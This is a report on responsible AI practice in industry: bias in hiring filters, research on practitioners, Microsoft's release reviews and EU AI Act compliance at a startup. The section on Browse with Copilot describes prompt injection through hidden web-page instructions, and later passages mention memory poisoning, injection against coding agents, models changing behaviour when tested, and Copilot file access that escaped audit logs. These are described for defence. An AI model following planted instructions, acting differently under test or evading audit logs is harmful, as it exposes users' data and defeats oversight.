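# Building responsible AI into engineering work: teams, leadership and internal advocacy

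## What responsible AI work is and how companies came to do it

Responsible AI is the work of finding, reducing and taking responsibility for the harms an AI system may cause, including unfairness, unsafe behaviour and loss of privacy. Much of it is ordinary work, such as choosing data, testing a product on different groups of people, writing down its known faults or arguing for a delay. It falls to practitioners, meaning anyone whose job shapes an AI product, including designers, researchers and product managers as well as engineers and data scientists. Some have responsible AI in their job title, but many do it alongside another job.

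### Where harm enters a hiring filter

A hiring filter is software that reads job applications and decides, or recommends, who goes on to an interview. Its makers plan, build, test, release and then monitor it, as they would any other product. Harm can enter at any of these stages, often through a decision that looked purely technical at the time.

A team must decide early what the filter should predict. Employers want people who will do the job well, but they have no record of how rejected applicants would have done, so a team may fall back on a stand-in such as recruiters' ratings of past candidates. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates the problem with an invented case. An engineer notices that a smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, so she adds many more pictures of women, and the results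 improve. A colleague whose model rates few women as suitable job candidates tries the same remedy and collects many more women's applications, but the results don't change. More data helped the smile detector because it had lacked data on women. The hiring model had learned from human ratings that were a poor measure of actual qualification, and the added ratings had the same bias.

Suresh and Guttag sort the causes of harm into six kinds. Applied to a hiring filter, with a possible remedy for each, they come out like this:

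| Stage | Source of harm | In a hiring filter | What a team can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Historical bias: accurate data about an unequal world | Company records show mostly men in senior posts | Ask whether the filter should reproduce that pattern |
| Collecting data | Representation bias: too few examples of some people | Past applications came mostly from one region | Compare the data with the people who will apply |
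| Choosing features and labels | Measurement bias: a poor stand-in for the real quantity | Recruiters' ratings stand in for ability | Look for a closer measure of job performance |
| Building the model | Aggregation bias: one model for groups that differ | A career break means different things for different applicants | Check how well the model predicts within each group |
| Testing | Evaluation bias: test data or a yardstick unlike real use | One overall accuracy score hides errors on a small group | Report results group by group |
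| Release and monitoring | Deployment bias: people use the output in unsuitable ways | Recruiters treat a rough ranking as a verdict | Observe how recruiters use the scores |

Building a filter can now mean choosing a ready-made language model, and that choice can also affect which applicants pass. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen language models act as hiring managers and each judge 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two applicants in a pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, passed applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured applicants with Black names (two of them only weakly), by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap.

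The panel includes only one model from 2023, so the evidence for the apparent reversal over time is weak. The evidence that models differ from one another is stronger. Of two Meta models released four months apart, one produced the 3.01-point gap and the other almost none. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, showed no clear race gap but favoured women over men by 5.80 points, so a team that tested only for race would have approved it.

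Leaving race and sex out of the data and keeping a human in charge of the final decision are both weak safeguards against bias in hiring. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites work by Raghavan and colleagues showing that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when their inputs exclude the protected attribute. It also cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés alongside simulated AI systems with racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

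### Three levels of rules

Rules about this work operate at three levels. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) takes this scheme from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. At the industry level, governments and standards bodies make laws and standards that bind or guide many companies. At the organisation level, boards, executives and managers set policy for their employees. The team level covers what the people building the product test, record and change in their daily work.

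A hiring filter comes under all three. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high risk, and New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Older discrimination law also applies. In June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large employers use, must face claims that its tools discriminated against applicants. The ruling did not find that the software discriminates. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, alleges that he was rejected for more than 100 positions at companies using Workday's platform, according to HCAMag's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. In July the court refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

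Suppose the maker of such a filter responds with a policy that every model must pass a fairness test before release. Someone on the product team still has to choose which groups to compare, find data about them and decide how large a gap is too large. Policies often leave those questions open. *Responsible AI Governance* (2024), a literature review, lists 19 governance proposals at the organisation level, and only four of them make clear who should act and at what stage of development.

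### The main evidence on what companies do

Finding out how far rules reach the people who build products takes fieldwork. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) is the widest survey of that fieldwork and covers 161 studies of practitioners. Between October 2024 and August 2025, the researchers searched for peer-reviewed papers published from 2018 onwards. They chose 2018 because, by their account, most technology companies started engaging actively with responsible AI that year. The earliest papers they found date from 2019.

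The reviewers included only papers that reported research with people who work on AI in industry, through interviews, surveys, workshops or another standard method. They excluded papers that only present a tool, case studies without participants, work on general software ethics, and studies confined to academics or public-sector developers. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computing and other fields, and then followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. The number of such papers published per year grew from two in 2019 to 49 in 2024.

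This research relies mostly on what practitioners told researchers. The 161 papers include 106 interview studies, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 surveys. Twenty-six papers used workshops, and 18 of those also used interviews. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people at their work, and even fewer used controlled experiments. The sample is also heavily Western. Only nine papers include participants from Asia, and the papers' authors are most often based in the United States.

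Five of the nine reviewers list Microsoft Research as their affiliation, so most of the people assessing the industry in this review work for a company that sells AI. All nine had also published papers that met the review's criteria, so they were partly reviewing their own work. They don't especially favor companies in their conclusions, and they describe their methods in detail. Still, outsiders might have reached different judgments about which changes were real progress and which only looked like it.

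### From volunteers to formal roles

Deng and colleagues find that in studies published from 2019 to 2022, responsible AI work was improvised and usually depended on individuals who cared enough to start it, whereas studies published since then describe job titles, review procedures and routines.

Fairness testing, which checks whether a system's results differ systematically between social groups, illustrates the change. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the early baseline, based on interviews with 35 practitioners on 25 product teams and a survey of 267 more. Teams looked for security risks in advance but tended to investigate unfairness only after a customer complained. One software engineer's method was to release the model, and then "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey,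 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, while 36% said it gave none at all. Among the quarter or so of respondents who were asked about measurement, 23% said their team had fairness metrics and 20% said it ran automated fairness tests.

Most interviewees got no reward at work for their efforts, which they often made on their own time. Holstein and colleagues had sought out teams whose products had already drawn press coverage for bias, so their sample probably leaned towards people who took the problem seriously, and the typical team in 2018 may well have done less.

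Other early studies in the review describe similar conditions. Developers came across bias by chance or raised it at the water cooler. Some had instructions to respond to public scandals, and ideally avoid them, rather than to look for harmful bias. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked practitioners which company structures helped or hindered their work. Deng and colleagues count that study among several in which practitioners described no coherent company policy.

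Since 2023, by contrast, many practitioners have told researchers that their companies have set procedures for fairness testing. Some specialists have built dedicated pipelines for it, and some developers say they test habitually. Teams more often look for bias while defining the problem, before they have a model to test. User researchers now bring in evidence of harms that a metric would miss. Companies have created jobs for responsible AI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, and some practitioners' performance targets now include documentation that nobody used to reward.

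Practitioners in the United States and Britain often say that a new company policy or public debate first drew their attention to responsible AI. Europeans more often mention EU law, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law. Deng and colleagues find that the prospect of regulation also led some companies to write policies, create posts and set money aside before the law required it.

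The break around 2023 was probably less sharp than the papers' dates suggest, because publication lags behind practice. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), for instance, reports on fairness in recommender systems at large technology companies from interviews held in 2022. Most of the comparison is also between different people at different companies. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue, which is good evidence of a change in attention, at least among those 26.

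### Why awareness does not show that products became safer

Deng and colleagues distinguish between awareness (recognising that responsible AI exists and matters to the organisation), knowledge (having the skills to act on it) and attitude (how much weight it gets against competing aims such as speed or accuracy). The evidence of improvement is strongest for awareness. The review's findings on knowledge are much worse, with well over half the papers reporting a lack of training.

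Practitioners who are aware of bias but don't know how to test for it can produce fairness tests that reassure managers and colleagues without protecting anyone. In a 2022 study, practitioners who regarded sex as a sensitive attribute tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring it, a safeguard as weak as leaving sex out of a hiring filter. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then picked some to justify the model.

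Lack of time and money limits the work even where people have the skills. Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 fairness specialists from universities and industry for *Pragmatic Fairness*. Deng and colleagues cite the study as evidence that dedicated testing pipelines now exist, but it focuses on how competing interests, a lack of power or access and the struggle for colleagues' support push specialists into "satisficing", or settling for a satisfactory result instead of the best one. Most of the 161 papers include complaints about weak organisational support.

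Awareness of responsible AI (RAI) also spreads unevenly inside a single company. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is based on research done in 2023 inside a technology organisation that already had a governance team. The researchers came to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but they found it more pressing that practitioners felt disconnected from these tools or resisted them. The study covered one organisation and a handful of interviews, but the researchers also sat in on eight project meetings, so they did not have to rely only on what people chose to report.

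Symbolic compliance means adopting policies, roles or paperwork that satisfy a rule without changing products or reducing harm. It has a long history in hiring. The legal scholar Lauren Edelman showed how employers responded to anti-discrimination law by adding personnel procedures, which could become disconnected from any real reform. Courts still treated these procedures as evidence of diligence. Deng and colleagues suspect that something similar may already be happening with AI. The studies they reviewed in human resources, finance and healthcare found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the expertise to do it.

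Researchers can learn from interviews that a company has a fairness team, and perhaps what the team does day to day. To learn whether the team reduces the number of qualified applicants who are rejected, they would have to measure the decisions of the filter that screens applicants, and most of these studies were not designed to do that.

### Generative AI and frontier developers

Most of the 161 studies concern predictive systems, which sort or score things, as a traditional hiring filter does. Few deal with generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, and nearly all of those appeared late in the review period. It is unclear how far the findings apply to generative systems. To check a hiring filter for fairness, a team can compare its acceptance rates for men and women, but a chatbot may give millions of different answers with no information about the people receiving them.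 Practitioners told researchers that they struggle even to define a fair output for such a system.

Responsibility is also more spread out. A company that builds its filter on another firm's language model may know little about how the model was trained, and the other firm may never see the applications. If the filter rejects qualified people, each company has only part of the information an investigator would need.

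The review also identifies a gap in research on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Newer work has filled little of this gap. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners who evaluate products made with language models, but they build on existing models rather than train their own. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews that included research scientists at frontier companies and covered deployment decisions, but it focused on the automation of AI research and was not designed to examine how responsible AI work gets done.

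## Risk assessments and release reviews in the development process

A company that requires its teams to test a hiring filter for fairness still has to check whether they did so and whether the results are good enough to ship. Many companies use impact assessments and release reviews for this. The team writes an impact assessment before release, describing whom the system could affect, how it could harm them and what the team will do about it. A product must pass a release review before it ships, and the reviewers can demand changes or refuse approval.

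Microsoft has described its risk assessments and release reviews in detail. Because this is the company's own account, it is better evidence of what the rules require than of how strictly the company applies them.

### The four functions of the NIST framework

Microsoft organizes this work around the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

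Governing means setting the rules and deciding who is responsible for them. For a hiring filter, that would include naming who approves release and which tests are mandatory. Mapping means working out whom the system affects and what could go wrong, such as a model learning from recruiters' biased ratings. The team then measures those risks, for example by comparing how often qualified men and women pass. Managing means acting on the results. The team might retrain the model, limit its use or drop it. If they release the model, they keep checking it afterwards.

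Mapping at Microsoft starts with the impact assessment, according to the company's *Artificial Intelligence overview*. It also includes threat modelling, in which engineers work out how someone could attack a system, and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The functions overlap, since a test can expose a risk that nobody had mapped. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) adds a further step, release, in which central staff check that the product team has dealt with the risks.

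### Practices for governance, process and product

The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue by Lu and colleagues offers more specific practices in the form of patterns, which in software engineering are reusable solutions to recurring problems. The catalogue draws on 205 academic sources and 69 from companies, governments and other practitioners, and it lists the drawbacks of each pattern as well as its benefits.

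Governance patterns concern rules and the people who enforce them. One is a "building code" that bars anyone from selling a system until an assessor has approved it. Another is a regulatory sandbox, which lets a company try a product on a small scale, for a limited time, under looser rules. Lu and colleagues warn that a product may not work as well in a large deployment as it did in the sandbox. The same caution applies when a company first releases a product to only a few users.

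Process patterns cover how a team works at each stage of development, while product patterns are features of the system itself. One product pattern, the "federated learner", learns from data in many places without collecting it in one place, which helps to protect privacy. Some patterns depend on others. For example, a company can adopt a governance pattern that requires a list of every component in its software, but it also needs a registry in the product to keep that list current.

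A release reviewer has to consider all three groups. The makers of a hiring filter might follow every company rule and keep excellent test records, but still show recruiters a ranking that tempts them to ignore everyone below tenth place.

Lu and colleagues selected sources that presented a solution, whether or not anyone had shown that it worked. Their search also ended in July 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The catalogue is useful as a list of options, but it provides little evidence for choosing between them.

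### What starts a review and what the team submits

Microsoft sets requirements for product teams in its Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped produce the latest version. This version distinguishes AI that Microsoft develops from other companies' AI that Microsoft deploys, and it sets different requirements for models, for the platforms on which customers build, and for finished applications. Core requirements always apply, and scenario requirements are added for particular cases, such as agents or chatbots that hold long personal conversations. Microsoft can therefore change its rules for agents without revising the other requirements.

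The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means finding out whether any of its capabilities or uses need extra checks. An employee answers a few factual questions, and a tool then matches the case to a list of requirements. Governance specialists and the wider responsible AI staff advise on generative AI cases, and champions in the product groups help with daily questions.

Some cases also go to a stricter Sensitive Uses review, which the Office of Responsible AI, Microsoft's central team, runs. A case qualifies if the system could:

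- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

Foreseeable misuse counts as well as intended use. A hiring filter would almost certainly qualify under the first criterion.

The main document a team submits is the impact assessment. Under an earlier version of the Standard, which Microsoft describes as having 14 goals, the team uses it to record how it has met each goal's requirements. According to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft's submission to the OECD, teams must also consider "unsupported uses", which are uses that people could reasonably be expected to try but that the team did not design or test the system for. For example, a manager might use a hiring filter's scores to decide whom to dismiss.

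The product team supplies most of this information, so reviewers depend on how well the team understands its own system. A wrong answer to one of the opening questions could lead to a risky product getting too light a review. Microsoft says it has added quality control for this reason, but does not report an error rate. Practitioners who feel disconnected from responsible AI tools, like those in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, could easily give wrong answers in good faith.

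A submission can also look complete when it isn't. If a team reports only the fairness metrics that favour its model, a reviewer has no obvious reason to object.

### Tests and decisions

Product teams run the baseline tests. Central teams add their own tests for higher-impact work, including generative AI, the more capable general-purpose models and anything that counts as a Sensitive Use. Some of this testing is systematic measurement, which estimates how often a system fails, and some is red teaming. Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, but Microsoft reviews about 25 times as many generative AI cases in a year. Even if each operation had covered a different product, most products would have to rely on other tests.

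Those tests can mislead reviewers, who can receive a full set of results and still have a poor idea of how a product will behave in use. Microsoft's researchers found serious weaknesses in common red-teaming metrics and in tests where one AI system grades another. Microsoft also cites research showing that reasoning models change their behaviour when they detect a test.

Copilot Health, which answers health questions using a person's medical records and wearable data, is one of the better-documented cases of a Sensitive Uses review. The product team and the Office of Responsible AI identified two main risks: answers that rely on poor sources, and answers that miss something the user hasn't mentioned. For example, someone with calf pain may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight, although the two together can point to a blood clot. The team adopted a published method for rating health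 sources and designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions. In May 2026, Microsoft opened it only to selected adults in the United States because its pre-release user research had covered that population.

Testing also led Microsoft to change MAI-Image-1, its image generator. The team found that the model could add children to a scene when the prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". To reduce the risk of children appearing in worrying contexts, the team made the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures. The team clearly put safety ahead of the product's usefulness here, though Microsoft doesn't report how many harmless pictures the filter now blocks.

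Besides approving or refusing a release, reviewers can ask for further tests, require a safeguard or limit who gets the product first. For other companies' AI that Microsoft wants to deploy, the Standard also has a category of restricted uses, which cannot go ahead. But all seven product cases that Microsoft published with its 2026 report ended in a release. A company choosing examples of its own good practice has little reason to include a product it cancelled, so these cases are weak evidence of how willing reviewers are to refuse.

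Reviewers can realistically demand more when they see a project early. If a reviewer objects to using recruiters' ratings as a measure of ability while a hiring filter is still a plan, the team can look for a better measure. A week before launch, the same objection may require the team to collect new data and retrain the model, and a manager will be tempted to settle for a warning in the instructions. In 2025 Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI started a programme to advise teams on new capabilities, such as memory, before formal rules exist. This should mean some teams get advice earlier, but Microsoft gives no figures on how many cases still reach reviewers late.

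### About twelve cases every working day

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft counted more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. That is nearly two Sensitive Uses reviews and about ten generative AI reviews per working day, assuming about 250 working days a year. Some products may appear in both counts.

The Sensitive Uses team has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, with roughly twice as many in the latest year as in the average year before it.

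Whether ten generative AI cases a day is too many depends on how many people review them and how long each case takes, and Microsoft gives neither figure. Many cases may need little human attention, since software does the initial sorting. Microsoft calls them "reviews" in one part of its report but elsewhere describes them as cases that teams submitted for guidance, which could mean something much less thorough.

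Sensitive Uses cases are probably harder to review quickly. Nearly 30% were systems that Microsoft built for a particular customer, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. A reviewer may have to learn how a particular hospital works before judging such a system. An overloaded reviewer would probably skip this step, because the form can look complete without it.

Microsoft publishes no refusal or delay rates with these totals, so outsiders can't distinguish a demanding review from one that approves almost everything. A low refusal rate could mean either that reviewers are weak or that teams fix problems early and abandon their worst ideas before submitting them. To tell which, outsiders would also need to know how often reviewers demanded changes, whether teams made them, and how often approved products later caused harm.

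### Browse with Copilot, from first risks to release

Browse with Copilot is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It clicks, types and moves between pages for the user in Microsoft's Edge web browser. Microsoft first released it on 23 October 2025 as an optional preview called Actions in Edge.

Copilot Cowork, a related agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, went to Sensitive Uses review because it can act for the user. Browse with Copilot was probably reviewed for the same reason, although Microsoft doesn't say what triggered the review in its short summary of the case in *Principles and approach*.

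**Mapping.** The team identified privacy and prompt injection as risks. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. Microsoft's help page *Browse with Copilot* gives the example of a user who asks Copilot to order the ingredients for a recipe. The recipe page contains hidden instructions for the agent to visit another site and collect sensitive information instead.

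To measure the risk, the team tested the agent against realistic attacks. By the time of the launch, researchers, including some at Microsoft, had already published working attacks on early browser agents.

**Managing.** On launch day, Microsoft listed the agent's defences in *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025). Several could interrupt the recipe attack. By default, the agent could visit only sites on an approved list, though the user could allow others. A tool called Prompt Shields checked page content for malicious instructions. If the agent seemed to drift from its task, a second model could prompt it to stop and ask the user whether to continue. Even if all of these failed, the agent had no access to saved passwords and couldn't download files or open other programs.

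Microsoft launched the preview while it was still testing two more defences. Spotlighting helps the model separate the user's instructions from the text of a web page. Task Tracker looks for changes inside the model that suggest it has strayed from the user's request after reading outside material. Microsoft was therefore relying partly on the preview's small size and on warnings to the people who joined it.

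The effect of the review itself is harder to determine. In Microsoft's summary, the layered defences come after the red teaming, so the tests probably shaped some of them. But the launch post does not link any particular defence to a reviewer's demand. Reviewers may have insisted on the download ban, or the engineers may have planned it from the start.

The differences between the preview and the later version for paying subscribers in the United States are easier to see:

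| | October 2025 preview | Later subscriber version |
|---|---|---|
| Access to websites | Approved list by default, with a stricter option to ask every time | Same two options, plus a "Light" setting that allows most sites without asking |
| Saved data | No access to form-fill data, including passwords | No access to form-fill data, passwords or the browser's wallet |
| Banking and email sites | Agent stops and asks permission | Agent asks the user to watch or take control |
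| Purchases, bookings and sending email | No separate rule in the launch post | Agent asks for the user's attention |

Some of these changes tightened control and one loosened it. Microsoft itself labels the Light setting "least secure".

The later version still has an important weakness, because the agent can use the browser's cookies, the small files that keep people signed in to websites. If a user is already signed in to an account, the agent is too, and blocking saved passwords doesn't prevent this. Microsoft advises people not to use the agent for banking, medical records or highly confidential data. In a November 2026 note to Copilot users, Microsoft (2026) still warned that hidden instructions could deceive agents and told users to monitor the results closely.

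This leaves the user to manage a risk that the review did not remove, and there is reason to doubt how well that works. The people who followed biased hiring recommendations were also free to reject them. Supervising a browser is a different task, but it also depends on people staying alert while software does most of the work.

A business version, which Microsoft put into limited preview in May 2026, gives employers some of the responsibility. According to Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026), a company's IT staff decide whether to turn on the agent and which sites it may use.

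OpenAI has faced the same kind of attack on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. TechInformed reports that OpenAI's automated red teaming uncovered a new class of prompt injection, and that the company responded by training a model to resist such attacks and tightening its safeguards. OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams, which keep changing, and said it would have to keep strengthening its defences. Like Microsoft, then, it treats security testing as continuing after release. But TechInformed's account covers only one fix and doesn't identify who at OpenAI could have delayed or blocked the agent's release, or on what evidence, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's release reviews are stricter than Microsoft's.

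### Agents can change after approval

Release reviews work best when a product changes little after the review. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the tools and data it can access, information stored from earlier tasks, and often web pages that strangers can edit. If any of these change after approval, or if engineers replace the underlying model or connect a new tool, the original test results could be out of date.

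Microsoft accepts that one-off assessments and tests of individual models are less effective for agents and similar systems. More than 30% of its Sensitive Uses cases in the latest year involved such systems, which works out at two or three a week. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) argues that organisations must be able to see what their systems are doing and intervene, as well as assess them before deployment. Microsoft offers customers tools for this, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the argument is still good. Permission to send email poses little risk when an agent is confirming a meeting, but more when the agent has just read a confidential file and then a stranger's web page.

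One response is to set runtime limits, which are rules that software enforces while the agent works. In June 2026 Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification, an open format for writing such rules. Companies can use it to add checks before an agent calls a model, uses a tool or returns an answer. Microsoft also gives agents their own identities, so administrators can trace an action to a particular agent, limit what it can access and shut it down if necessary.

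Companies can also repeat tests after release. Microsoft's ASSERT tool turns a written policy into test cases, runs them against an agent and scores the results. Rerunning the tests while the agent is in use should catch some of the problems that a new model or tool introduces, if the policy covers them. Someone still has to decide which changes are large enough to send the agent back to the reviewers.

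Microsoft has changed its threat modelling too. Engineers now look for ways an agent could misuse a tool, gain permissions it shouldn't have or interfere with another agent. They also consider memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information for the agent to remember. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on these methods, though attendance doesn't measure how well they can use them.

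Human approval is another common safeguard, but its strength depends on how it is given. Copilot Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. A user who tells it to reply to every customer may therefore approve dozens of emails without reading them.

### What happens when something goes wrong

After release, Microsoft monitors its products and investigates reports from users and outside researchers. It has written response playbooks for 13 topics, and its staff practise using them. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reported problems, received over 11,000 submissions in 2025. More than 600 became full AI safety or security cases.

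Microsoft classed 28% of those cases as "not a vulnerability" and another 7.4% as "not a safety harm". About 21% involved information disclosure, and 13% involved what Microsoft calls AI-derived harm. These figures don't show how well Microsoft's release reviews work, because the company does not separate problems that reviewers should have caught from those that nobody could have foreseen.

One case shows how a released product can undermine the monitoring meant to protect it. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a record in the audit log that Microsoft's business customers rely on. A second logging system had captured the activity. Microsoft searched more than 90 million records, found no evidence that anyone had harmed customers this way, and fixed the fault. Without the second system, Microsoft would have found it much harder to learn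 whether anyone had used the flaw.

### Approving code that AI has written

AI also writes some of the software that goes through these reviews. Many Microsoft engineers use GitHub Copilot, which can now change several files at once, run tests and suggest fixes. Microsoft tried it with a few teams before offering it more widely. The company also limits which AI models engineers may use on more sensitive code.

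AI-written code goes through the same basic checks as other code. An engineer submits a proposed change (a pull request) for review. Branch protection, a setting on the shared code, can block changes that don't meet the required conditions. Automated tests check for faults, and security tools scan for known kinds of weakness.

A person may not read every line in these checks. Microsoft lists forms of human oversight that include approval of AI suggestions, closer review of high-risk changes, and automated checking that passes only some cases to a human. The last may be reasonable for a small change to a web page, but it relies on the software to identify dangerous changes.

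Attackers also target coding agents. The Security Response Center received notably more reports of prompt injection against them in 2025. An attacker could hide an instruction in a file that the agent reads, and the agent might then write a security flaw into the product. A reviewer who checks only whether the new feature works could easily miss the flaw.

Faster coding makes reviewing changes harder. In early internal studies, developers using GitHub Copilot finished certain coding tasks 55% faster. If engineers submit more changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, either each change gets less human attention or automated checks approve more of them.

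## Turning policies and laws into engineering tasks

A company can have an AI policy, and even a certificate for how it manages AI, while its engineers don't know what to change in the product. The policy often covers how the company runs itself, but the engineers need to know what their particular software must do. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act illustrate the difference.

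ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. *ISO/IEC 42001*, an explainer from the American standards body ANSI, defines such a system as the connected parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. Auditors can certify that a company has one. *BS ISO/IEC 42001*, from the British standards body BSI, lists consultants, policy staff, senior managers and AI researchers among the standard's likely users, but not software engineers.

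The AI Act instead sets requirements for each AI system, such as what it must log, how its maker must document it and what its users must be able to find out. A company could therefore have a certified management system, with a written policy and a named person in charge, and still sell a hiring filter that keeps no record of how it ranked applicants.

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) call this gap between company policy and team practice the "last mile", after the final and often hardest stretch of a delivery route. They studied it at a startup that makes software for training and supporting industrial workers and had about ten people in development and related roles. The startup held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the EU had not recognised that standard as sufficient for meeting the Act's high-risk rules. None of its products counted as high risk, but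 its leaders wanted to prepare in case future ones did.

### Fourteen requirements and a 90-minute workshop

One of the two researchers was also the startup's AI Governance Officer, which gave them access to the team that outsiders rarely get. The officer worked from the text of the Act because existing guidance mostly explained the law without telling a development team what to build. After consulting legal scholars, the officer selected the provisions that mattered most to developers: Articles 9 to 15, 50 and 72, and Annex IV. The officer left duties that fell mainly on company leaders or outside assessors for separate treatment.

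This produced 14 requirements in six groups. The startup's chief technology officer (CTO) checked that they were relevant to the team's work. In November 2025, eight employees met to discuss them: three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner. The meeting lasted 90 minutes, the most the company would pay for, and the governance officer fitted it into a strategy session the company had already planned.

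The employees split into three small teams, each with two groups of requirements. They wrote down what they already did, what the product needed and what they could do next. Then everyone placed the resulting ideas on a chart of impact against effort, discussing each one until they agreed.

| Group | Requirements | Where the employees mostly placed them |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Technical documentation | Low impact, high effort |
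| Data governance | Data governance | Low impact, high effort |
| Risk management | Risk management | Low impact, high effort |
| Transparency | Announcing changes; making the system interpretable; telling people they are dealing with AI; marking AI-made content | High impact, low effort |
| Performance evaluation | Logging; metrics and validation; robustness; cybersecurity | High impact, high effort |
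| Human oversight and monitoring | Design for human oversight; instructions for use; monitoring after release | High impact, low effort |

Afterwards the researchers turned the ideas into specific actions and agreed a 12-month plan with the CTO. The actions went into Jira, which the company used to assign and track all its development work, so they had to compete with the other tasks there.

### From Article 12 to a working log

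Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so people can identify risks and monitor the system after release. The governance officer reduced this to one requirement, a logging system.

At the workshop, the employees discussing performance realised that Langfuse, a tool they already wanted to install for finding bugs, would also help them meet the legal requirement. Langfuse is open source and records a language model's inputs and outputs, how long each step takes and what it costs. The resulting task was "Set up Langfuse instance".

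Two developers spent about 32 person-hours on it over two working days. On the first day they ran into a configuration problem. The CTO allowed them only one more day, because a longer delay could have made the company miss a delivery to a customer, and they finished in time. When a customer reports an error, engineers can now trace what happened instead of relying on the customer's description.

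The finished task did not fully cover Article 12. For certain high-risk systems, the log must also identify the people who verified the results. The startup's log identifies the customer organisation but not the individual user. To record individual users, the developers would have to change how users log in and what the software stores about them, which could conflict with privacy. The startup is not breaking the law, since its products aren't high risk. But a developer who saw the finished task in Jira would have no obvious way to know that part of the article had not been covered.

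### Convergence, existing practice and disconnection

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos sort the employees' reactions into three kinds. Logging is their main example of convergence, where a legal duty matches something the developers already want.

In other cases the startup's existing practice was enough. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. A two-hour audit found that the name, icon and opening message of the startup's chatbot already did this, so the company only had to write down the finding.

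The third reaction was disconnection, where employees could not see how a requirement would improve the product. Technical documentation was the clearest case. The governance officer interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the system with them, which took about eight hours in total. The developers considered the benefit beyond compliance "negligible" and worried about keeping the diagrams current. They also had reason to wait, because detailed work might not fit the simpler documentation template that the Act promises small companies. The European Commission had still not published that template 20 months after the Act's enactment.

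Developers responded similarly to risk management, because they felt that they already looked for risks when they tested and reviewed code. The team struggled to work out which data governance duties applied, because the startup builds on other companies' models instead of training its own.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos think the employees were judging each requirement by who would benefit. Requirements that helped users or developers ranked high, while those that mainly helped auditors ranked low. This explanation fits the results, but the ranking is based only on what eight people thought would improve their product, so it doesn't show which requirements protect the public. For a hiring filter, data governance is the requirement most likely to make someone ask whether recruiters' ratings measure ability. A team that dismissed it as paperwork could build the rest of the system carefully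 and still produce a filter that rejects the wrong people.

### How far the startup's experience can be trusted

The employees filled in one survey before the workshop and another straight after it. Both contained the same eight statements about governance and product quality. The paper reports only a few of the results, without a full before-and-after comparison. In the second survey, seven of the eight employees agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time and resources. Four wanted developers and the governance officer to decide on new requirements together, and two wanted to help implement them.

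The evidence that attitudes changed is therefore mostly written comments. One employee now saw governance "less like a necessary evil", and another had not realised how much the company had in common with the law. But the employees wrote these comments on forms that asked for their names, for a colleague who had just run the workshop and whose job was to promote governance. As a precaution, an outsider helped run the session and kept separate notes, and the second researcher had no tie to the company.

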